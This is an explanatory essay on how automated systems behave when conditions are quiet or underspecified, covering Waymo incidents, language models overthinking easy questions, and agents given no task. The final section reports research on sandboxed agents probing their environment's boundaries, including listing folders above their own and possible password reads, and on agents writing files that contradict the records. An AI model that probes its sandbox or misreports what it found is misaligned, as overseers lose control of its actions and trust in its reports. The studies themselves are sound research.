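In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, complained about a stream of empty Waymo taxis, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026). One neighbour told the local station WSB-TV that about 50 cars had come through between six and seven the previous morning. This estimate may include the same cars more than once. Videos of the street showed more than a dozen cars.

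Waymo replied that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It also told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in certain busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its fleet partner on the problem (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). It didn't explain why the cars had gone to Battleview Drive.

The cars drove to the end of the street, turned around and left, which is reasonable driving for a car with that route. They had no passengers, but each presumably still had a destination, so the driving policy was not idle. Waymo's statement suggests that fleet routing, a separate task from driving, was the cause. A routing program may use learned forecasts of demand, but nothing published shows that a forecast caused this episode.

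The driving policy may have played a larger part in what happened when a resident put a child-safety sign in the road. The sign kept the Waymos out of the cul-de-sac, and at one point eight of them were stuck trying to turn around. By then other Waymos had crowded the street, so conditions were not quiet.

A month later, residents of a Los Angeles neighbourhood said that Waymos were parking on their streets at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). This too seems to concern where the company keeps its waiting cars.

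### Honking in a San Francisco car park

In the summer of 2024, Waymos parked between rides in a San Francisco car park began honking at one another. A neighbour said the noise had woken him at about four in the morning (ABC7 Chicago, *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars*, 2024). Waymo said the honking came from software meant to prevent slow-speed collisions, for example when another car backs out of a parking space and gets too close. The car park was full of Waymos, which often manoeuvred close to each other.

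Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* describes the honk as mandated by the software, which suggests a hand-written rule. The rule seems to have worked as written, since other cars were close by. Its programmers were probably thinking of ordinary streets and didn't foresee a car park where every car followed the same rule. Programmers can correct such a rule by editing it, but this one took several attempts. The honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

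### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some Waymos stood still at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

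Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about five o'clock, and Waymo suspended service at 5:55. Between noon and eleven at night, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though not all of these were at dark lights. In more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

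A small increase in requests can cause long waits, even if the cars have not become any worse at handling dark lights. Suppose four workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer eight a minute. At seven requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At ten a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

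A dark traffic light is a sparse input in a narrow sense, because it doesn't show a car whose turn it is. But the surrounding streets were congested, and Waymo said the same cars had handled dark lights all afternoon. The main fault was apparently in the confirmation procedure, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had fewer cars and was still adapting to a larger fleet. A learned component may have made the cars uncertain, but developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when they are uncertain (Fortune, 2025).

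Nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in presenting the failure as a staffing backlog. The sun set at about five that day, and Waymo doesn't say whether darkness made its cars ask for help more often. San Francisco told the commission of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

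### Comparing calm and busy miles

None of these cases clearly shows a learned policy failing because its surroundings were quiet. Even a long list of clear cases wouldn't show that quiet makes failure more likely, because so much driving happens in quiet conditions. In the invented example below, a fleet makes most of its needless stops on quiet roads but has a higher rate of them on busy roads.

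| Roads | Miles driven | Needless stops | Stops per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90,000 | 90 | 1 |
| Busy | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |

Of the stops, 82% happened on calm roads, but stops were twice as likely per mile on busy roads as on calm ones.

A fair comparison needs to group both failures and exposure by how much traffic was around the car. The right measure of exposure depends on the failure. For false braking, it would be the miles driven with cruise control on, with and without a vehicle ahead. The failures would need to be counted from braking records instead of complaints, because drivers rarely notice needless braking in traffic. For dark traffic lights, exposure would be the number of dark junctions that cars reached in light and in heavy traffic. For the inertia problem, the number of times a stopped car had a good reason to move would be a better measure than miles, because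 a stuck car doesn't add any miles.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to divide such failures on public roads by traffic density. California's public data come closest, but they divide Waymo's miles by whether the car had a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026) used them to study how much Waymo drove without passengers in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*. Abdelhalim notes that the published reports are heavily redacted because the operators claim confidentiality, but monthly totals for trips and miles are available.

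These totals allow a rough check on whether empty cars need more help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Stops for remote help were 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters. If empty cars had needed help twice as often per mile as occupied ones, the rate would have risen to about 5.1, assuming nothing else changed. But Waymo was also returning to freeways after a pause, which could have hidden a difference. Empty cars may also drive in heavy traffic, so these figures are weak evidence about quiet roads.

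Serious problems also occur in busy places. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order came after Waymo cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101.

Better data may come from rules that took effect in California in April 2026. They require companies that run driverless taxi services to report every quarter how many miles their vehicles travelled and when and where any became immobilised (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Researchers with access to these reports could match each incident to traffic counts for that street and hour. They would also need the miles broken down by traffic level, which the DMV's memo doesn't mention. Only companies that are still testing their vehicles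 must report hard braking, so the reports won't show how often taxis in regular service brake for no reason.

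## Language models on questions that are too easy

A customer might ask the delivery company's chatbot, "The robot had three parcels and has delivered one. How many are left?" The language model behind the chatbot should answer "two" and stop. Some models instead write hundreds of words first, and on certain easy questions they give an answer that fits a harder question. This may be partly because models learn little during training from questions they already answer reliably.

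### How training drops easy questions

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Group-based training compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. GRPO, the standard version, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so an answer i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

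Suppose the model answers the parcel question eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, even if one answer is a single word and another fills a page.

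*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore drops such questions. It collects 16 answers to each question, discards the question if all or none are right, and draws new questions until the batch is full. A question that the model gets right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% chance of being dropped in a given round, compared with about 19% for one it gets right 90% of the time. When the developers added this step, their model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. They had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty would have applied to easy questions too.

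As a model improves, more of its training questions become too easy to be useful. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model eventually got about 75% of its 12,000 training questions right on every attempt, which left only about 3,000 to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) warns that DAPO's filter biases training towards a narrow range of medium-difficulty questions.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

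Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models to add 2 and 3. One early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens (words or parts of words). It reached 5 after 39 tokens, then checked the result by subtraction and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. On average, the reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models.

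Overthinking means using more text than a question needs. Chen and colleagues measured it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Both models still wrote more in total on hard problems, because each solution was longer.

The extra solutions rarely changed the result, so this overthinking mainly wastes time and money. When a model's response contained the right answer, its first solution was already right in more than 92% of cases. On elementary-school word problems, QwQ used 742 tokens on average and scored 96.9%, while an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B, used 166 and scored 95.6%. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that wrote no reasoning scored between 81% and 97% on the easy questions.

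### Why answers to solved questions grow

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers to questions it got right on every attempt at the start of training kept getting longer. This would be surprising if solved questions had no effect on training. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another round of checking, became more common in answers to both easy and hard questions.

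The same weights produce the answers to all questions, so an update that helps with hard ones also changes the rest. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, write the effect on an easy question as approximately

change in log π(a | s) ≈ η ρ ∇log π(a | s) · g.

Here s is an easy question with a partly written answer, and a is a possible next token. The average update from hard questions is g, their share of the training data is ρ, and η is the step size. The easy question contributes nothing to g, but the probability of a still changes unless g is perpendicular to the gradient ∇log π(a | s). For example, if the hard questions make "wait" more likely after any result, the model may write "wait" after "two parcels" too.

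Rewards can also reinforce unnecessary checking directly, because each reward applies to a whole answer. If a model solves a problem and then checks the solution three times, training makes both the solution and the checks more likely. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes this explanation for why a small model repeated and rechecked its answers more as its accuracy improved.

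The difficulty of the training questions seems to matter too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one question at a time. Training on easy questions strengthened internal features associated with short, direct reasoning. Training on hard questions made answers longer, but the features it strengthened were associated more with filler and connecting phrases than with calculation.

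### Keeping easy questions in training

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, kept more easy questions in the training data. They had Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, answer each candidate question 16 times. They removed the questions it always got right, which would have taught it nothing, but kept a large share that it usually got right. They then trained the model on this mixture for 1,050 steps and on harder questions for another 255, limiting each answer to 16,384 tokens throughout.

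The table gives results before training and after each stage. The averages cover six benchmarks. GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems, is among the easiest of them.

| Model | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Length on GSM-Plus (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11,491 | 61.7% | 73.3% | 1,792 |
| After the easier mixture | 6,270 | 63.9% | 60.0% | 2,124 |
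| After the harder questions | 5,712 | 68.5% | 70.0% | 1,893 |

Answers became half as long, and average accuracy rose. The whole rise came from one benchmark of very hard problems, on which the score went from 4.6% to 47.4%. Average accuracy on the other five barely changed, going from 73.1% to 72.8%. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the final drop on it amounts to one question, though after the first stage the model was getting four fewer right.

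The easy questions may not have shortened the answers. Bounhar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without them, and the token limit also favours short answers. At the start of training, more than 15% of the model's answers reached the limit, and an answer cut off before its result earns no reward. Answers to the easiest questions, those in GSM-Plus, became 5.6% longer after training.

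Wan and colleagues ran the missing comparison with a similar model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it once on a full set of about 17,000 mathematics questions and once on only the hard ones, which the untrained model had solved in at most four of eight attempts. Both runs had the same token limit. The team then measured the length of answers to test questions that the model already solved reliably, and compared it with the shortest average length the model had reached on those questions at any point in the full run without losing accuracy.

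After 400 steps, these answers were 40 to 45% longer than that minimum in the full run and 50 to 58% longer in the hard-only run, depending on how the team chose the easy questions. Overall accuracy improved by 11.8 percentage points in both runs, so leaving out easy questions made the problem worse without making the model more accurate. But most of the lengthening happened in the full run too, where the easy questions had no effect once the model had mastered them. The test was small, with only 26 questions in one of the easy sets, and the easy questions were competition problems rather than trivial sums.

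A separate training signal for solved questions may help more. When all the model's answers to a question are right, Wan and colleagues' method trains the model to imitate a running average of its own recent versions. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced the average length of answers to easy questions from 997 to 859 tokens and increased that of answers to hard ones from 2,329 to 2,511. Accuracy rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. When the model instead imitated its original, untrained version on easy questions, answers were even shorter, but accuracy fell to 30.4%.

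When every answer in a group is correct, Wu and colleagues cut off the unusually long ones, and an answer loses its reward if the cut removes its result. This affected only about 0.5% of answers in training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 5,483 to 1,249 tokens per answer on MATH500, and its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.2%. A 32-billion-parameter model with a strict token limit fell from 72.4% to 65.3% accuracy on the 2024 competition, so the method can also remove reasoning that hard questions need.

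### When reasoning doesn't help

Overthinking can make a model less accurate as well as slower. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without written reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

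The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but all the models failed on the largest ones. On simple puzzles, the reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

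The failures on large puzzles drew the most criticism. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, objects that some puzzles had no solution, that models hit limits on how much they could write, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, point out that the comment began as a joke but consider some of its criticisms legitimate. These objections hardly affect the result for small puzzles, which models can solve in a few moves. That result is modest, though, because the two kinds of model did about equally well on some of these puzzles.

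### A river crossing in which everyone fits in the boat

Malek and colleagues found a much larger failure when they made famous puzzles trivial. In one original puzzle, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kilograms have to cross a river with 20 kilograms of supplies, in a boat that holds 100 kilograms. They need nine crossings because somebody has to keep bringing the boat back. The trivial version raises the limit to 300 kilograms, so the boat can carry all 290 kilograms of people and supplies in one crossing.

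Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kilograms was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kilograms, and it planned five crossings. One crossing carried 170 kilograms, which would have been impossible in the original puzzle. The model had used the new limit but kept the original method of going back and forth.

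River-crossing puzzles nearly always have a boat too small to carry everything at once, because a larger boat would make the solution obvious. In a model's training data, text that starts like the trivial version therefore usually continues with a series of trips. Only the boat's capacity suggests a different continuation, and the learned prior can outweigh it. The trivial version is easier to solve than the original, but it is less similar to the training data.

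Malek and colleagues made trivial versions of 97 puzzles. For 64 of them, they also produced a reworded version with the same logic but a different setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original (97) | Trivial (97) | Trivial (64) | Trivial and reworded (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
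| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, but improved when the trivial versions were reworded to no longer resemble the famous puzzles. Many wrong answers reproduced the original solution almost exactly, including 22 of OpenAI's o1's answers to the 97 trivial puzzles. In another puzzle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. The correct answer is five ducks, but o1 answered three, as in the original riddle, and explained that "the chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

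The way the team chose its puzzles exaggerates these gaps. The team instructed the people writing trivial versions to check that large models got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models solved them. It kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models fail on trivial puzzles in general. The copied solutions are better evidence than the percentages that the models were following the original puzzles.

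The rewording results also suggest that ease was not the main problem, since the reworded puzzles were just as easy but their text did not point to a famous solution. Malek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing a problem's numbers or adding irrelevant details lowered scores without making the problem easier. A model could presumably fail on a river puzzle with an even smaller boat for the same reason.

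### Errors at every level of difficulty

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether people can trust language models on easy questions by comparing several families of models on tasks that people had found easy or hard. The models generally did better on tasks that were easier for people. But users could not rely on the models to avoid errors, or on human checkers to spot them, at any level of difficulty. Models that seemed able to add 50-digit numbers could still get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

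Rare errors on easy questions can do more harm than frequent errors on hard ones, because people are less likely to check easy answers. Suppose a model gets 1% of 900 easy questions and 40% of 100 hard questions wrong, and its user carefully checks only the hard ones. The user catches all 40 errors on the hard questions but misses all nine on the easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the collection can't show whether such errors had become rarer.

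### Which failures remain in 2026

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models in these studies, and some of the failures have disappeared. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a river-crossing puzzle at increasing difficulty. Most broke down between levels 2 and 6, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable at every level. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 255 human-written puzzles. It describes plain riddles as "the solved genre", while puzzles that hide information in their presentation remain unsolved.

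*GIM* (2026) includes an altered version of the puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, which comes closer than ordinary riddles to testing whether a model notices that a famous puzzle has changed. The traveller also has a dove, which provides five kilograms of lift, and the raft has a weight limit. With the dove's help, the traveller can take the cabbage with either animal, so three crossings are enough instead of the usual seven. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark, each at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.796 out of 1. The scoring gives partial credit, so this average doesn't show how many answered "three". The models may also have lost points on the puzzle's arithmetic rather than by following the old solution.

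Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles. The gap between scores on the trivial and original puzzles may already have been closing in 2025, since o3 scored 75% on the 64 trivial versions and 73% on their originals. Overthinking still occurred in the 2026 training experiments, but those used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial models. Recent models still fail on easy software tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that changed already-fixed code in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests.

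## Language-model agents that are given no task

Even an easy question specifies what a language model should produce, but an agent without a task has to find something to do or end the session, and its instructions contain little guidance. Some agents start projects, and others write at length about their own nature. In the largest study, most agents read files, often the same ones repeatedly, until they ran out of turns.

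### Ten cycles of free time

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory for storing notes and a way to message a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself that became the input for the next cycle. Szeider told each agent in its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

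Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Reflection on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one of the project runs, o3 designed a search algorithm based on the scent trails of ants and wrote a simulation of it. It could not run the program, but it found four bugs by working through the code step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator but read its notes instead, so it switched to predicting broader kinds of action. Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship once every plank has been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness.

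Three of the six models kept to one pattern in every run. Szeider calls this deterministic, but three runs per model are too few to establish that. A model that reflected on its own nature in 80% of runs would still do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so repeated runs would tend to resemble each other anyway.

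The set-up encouraged some of this behaviour. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the operator's replies sometimes gave it a direction. For example, when Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what an agent with freedom would investigate.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session. But the agents could only write notes and send messages, so this is little evidence about agents with access to real systems. Their descriptions of their own experience aren't reliable evidence of it either. When Szeider asked all six models to rate the runs on a ten-point scale, from no experience to full human-level awareness, the same run could score from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

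### Nearly empty folders and full ones

Kozachek and Srivastava's comparison of nearly empty and full folders was much larger. They built four sets of full folders, each based on a recurring job in a public service, such as planning hospital ward staffing for the next quarter. The records included problems an agent could find and work on, such as pending reviews and missing data.

Ten models each ran 15 times in every set of folders under each of four instructions, making 2,400 runs in total. Three instructions, such as "Do what you want," left the agent free to choose what to do. The fourth was to summarize the files briefly. Another 1,000 runs used the nearly empty folders.

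Of the 1,800 free runs with records, 80.3% were "idle", meaning that the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. An agent could still be active during an idle run. Agents read at least some of the records in 96.9% of the free runs, and over all 2,400 runs they spent 27.3% of their turns re-reading files. In one run, Mistral Small opened the introductory file on its first turn and read it again on its fiftieth.

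The agents could end the session at any time with a "finish" command. An agent read at least five of the records, wrote nothing and then finished in only 2.7% of the free runs. In another 6.3%, it wrote only generic filler, such as a file containing "hello world". It wrote something specific and accurate in 9.3% of runs, and something that contradicted the records in 1.4%.

The set-up caused part of this idleness. In 32.4% of the free runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but none of its seven commands let it ask anyone. One of the free instructions was also to explore the environment, so reading was a reasonable response.

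The table compares the free runs in the two environments.

| Measure | Nearly empty folders | Folders with records |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Runs in which the agent stated that it needed an instruction | 1.2% | 32.4% |
| Boundary-probing turns per run | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Re-reading turns per run | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Reflection turns per run | 1.97 | 2.91 |

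The averages in the first row are similar, but individual models changed substantially. With records present, Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2% of runs, up from 10.7% without them, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. An agent's behaviour in an empty environment also poorly predicted whether it would read the records in a full one.

### What counted as boundary probing

The agents could run Python programs, but only inside their own folder and with a limited set of software libraries. Their probing was mostly harmless and included reasoning about blocked libraries and listing the contents of the folder above their own. Attempts to read passwords could also count as probing, but in the runs with records, Kozachek and Srivastava found few attempts to get out of the restricted environment.

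In the nearly empty folders, Apertus-8B averaged 2.15 probing turns per run, Mistral Small averaged 0.11, and GPT-4.1-mini never probed. Excluding Apertus and Gemma-3-12B, whose commands were often unreadable there, probing still fell from 0.82 turns to 0.26 when records were present.

The extra reading explains only part of the fall in probing. Even if agents with records read nine more files for the first time, this and the additional re-reading would take up only about a quarter of their 50 turns, while probing fell by 60%. Asking for a summary reduced probing by about as much as adding records did, so having something definite to work on may matter more than the number of files.

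The wording of the instructions can matter as much as either. In a small pilot, Kozachek and Srivastava reworded two of the free instructions without changing their meaning. One model's probing in the nearly empty folders fell from about three turns per run to almost none. In the folders about a city budget, new wordings raised Llama's probing from 0.13 turns per run to between 0.6 and 1.0.

The ten models were also mostly small or old, and newer ones may behave differently. Kozachek and Srivastava later tried a vague instruction of the kind an office worker might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved almost as they had with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, was idle in only 10% of its runs and worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87%. But in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

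### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In tests before release, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence, according to the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025.

The conversations then followed a regular pattern. The copies greeted each other and discussed whether they had experiences, then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations drift towards and stay in. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one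 transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

The researcher who ran these experiments recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations took this path, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this.

Even in automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. Agents that ran a shop also drifted into similar talk when they chatted overnight. When Anthropic let the two copies end their conversation, however, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually had not reached the spiritual stage.

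### How later models behave

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a range of models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, with instructions such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of the conversations by models from the 4.5 generation onwards.

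The later models still got stuck in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66%. For Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. In one example, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then said goodbye repeatedly, each promising to let the other have the last word.

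Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience, a closely related subject, so the fall is partly due to how Anthropic divided the topics. In some conversations, the models began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

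Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no section on such conversations, so the April figures may not describe Anthropic's newest models.

Other companies' models also settle into their own habits. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal test posted online, had copies of many models talk to each other for 30 turns from five different opening instructions. It reports that each model ended in roughly the same state whichever instruction it started from. One pair of copies ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. A reader questioned whether the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations used the stated set-up, because the copies wrote from the start as if they knew they were talking to another AI.

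### Training in which every episode has a task

One possible cause is that training rarely shows a model what to do without a task. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They put agents in three simulated environments, including a household and a crafting game, and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. For each environment, the team had listed M things worth discovering, such as rooms, objects and ways to use them. An agent's coverage was

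coverage = (number of listed things discovered) / M.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks made agents explore less. Average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the household environment, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 12 steps instead of 37.

Ye and colleagues then trained agents on a mixture that also rewarded coverage. In the household, these agents discovered more than the task-only ones at every step limit the team tried. When they failed at ordinary tasks, they repeated an earlier action 24.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the task-only agents. This repetition resembles the re-reading in Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, though an instruction to explore is already a task of sorts.

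Small models also seem to rely on familiar exercises when they have to invent a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B set its own goals over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common exercises in training data. It also failed to record finished tasks and then set them again. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that nobody had trained the model to generate tasks, but they didn't test this by retraining it.

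Training can affect what an agent notices even when it has a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions where agents would see them. On AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of the command that would reveal the solution in 97.54% of runs but used the command in 0.53%.

The team also trained the same model separately on two collections of tasks. After training on AppWorld alone, it used the planted solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, compared with 6.3% after training on more varied terminal tasks. On the terminal tasks, the narrowly trained model used the solutions less often mainly because it found fewer of them. When it did find one, it used it in 62% of cases, compared with 63% for the other model. The evidence that narrow training makes agents ignore what they see therefore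 comes only from AppWorld.

Training on tasks doesn't always prevent exploration. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% coverage in Ye and colleagues' environments, although Anthropic presumably trained it on many tasks. This explanation also doesn't predict what an agent will do instead, since GPT-5 built things while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. The earlier robot-arm experiment was a stronger test, because adding examples of holding still to the training data stopped the arms from completing tasks nobody had requested. None of these studies gave language-model agents examples of ending the session when they have no task.

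### Habits of the assistant role

Developers train chat models to answer every message and to be friendly and helpful. Two copies in conversation may therefore treat each other as users. If each copy answers every goodbye politely and neither can end the conversation, they will go on saying goodbye. This explanation fits the circular endings of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations and the experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4 stopped after seven turns when they had a way to end the conversation.

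One would also expect an assistant without a task to wait for instructions. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders with records, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it needed a task in 62% of free runs. Across all ten models, such statements were far more common in these folders than in the nearly empty ones, perhaps because the records suggested an office where somebody would normally give instructions. If so, the behavior depends on the folder's contents as well as on the lack of a task.

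Later generations of Claude stopped showing spiritual bliss under the same instructions, which suggests that some part of training matters. But Anthropic doesn't say what it changed, and the models differ in many ways besides their assistant training. None of these studies gave the same open-ended instructions to a model before and after its assistant training, which would be a better test.

### Text that feeds back on itself

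A small tendency can also grow when a model keeps responding to its own output. Suppose that xₜ measures how effusive the t-th message in a conversation is. Each reply adds a fixed amount of warmth, a, to a share b of the warmth in the message before it:

xₜ₊₁ = a + b xₜ.

If b is between 0 and 1, the conversation approaches a/(1 − b) wherever it starts. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches 5.2 after seven replies and 9.6 after 30, close to its limit of 10. Raising b to 0.95 doubles the limit to 20, so a small difference between two models can lead to very different endings.

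Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* makes this argument without the formula. It compares the conversations to games in which an AI repeatedly copies its own picture, exaggerating a slight bias until the picture becomes a caricature.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, models passed texts along a chain, each rewriting or continuing the text it received. Biases too small to matter in a single text could add up along the chain. The pull towards particular kinds of text was stronger with open-ended instructions than with more constrained tasks, which is fairly direct evidence that a lack of constraints strengthens the drift.

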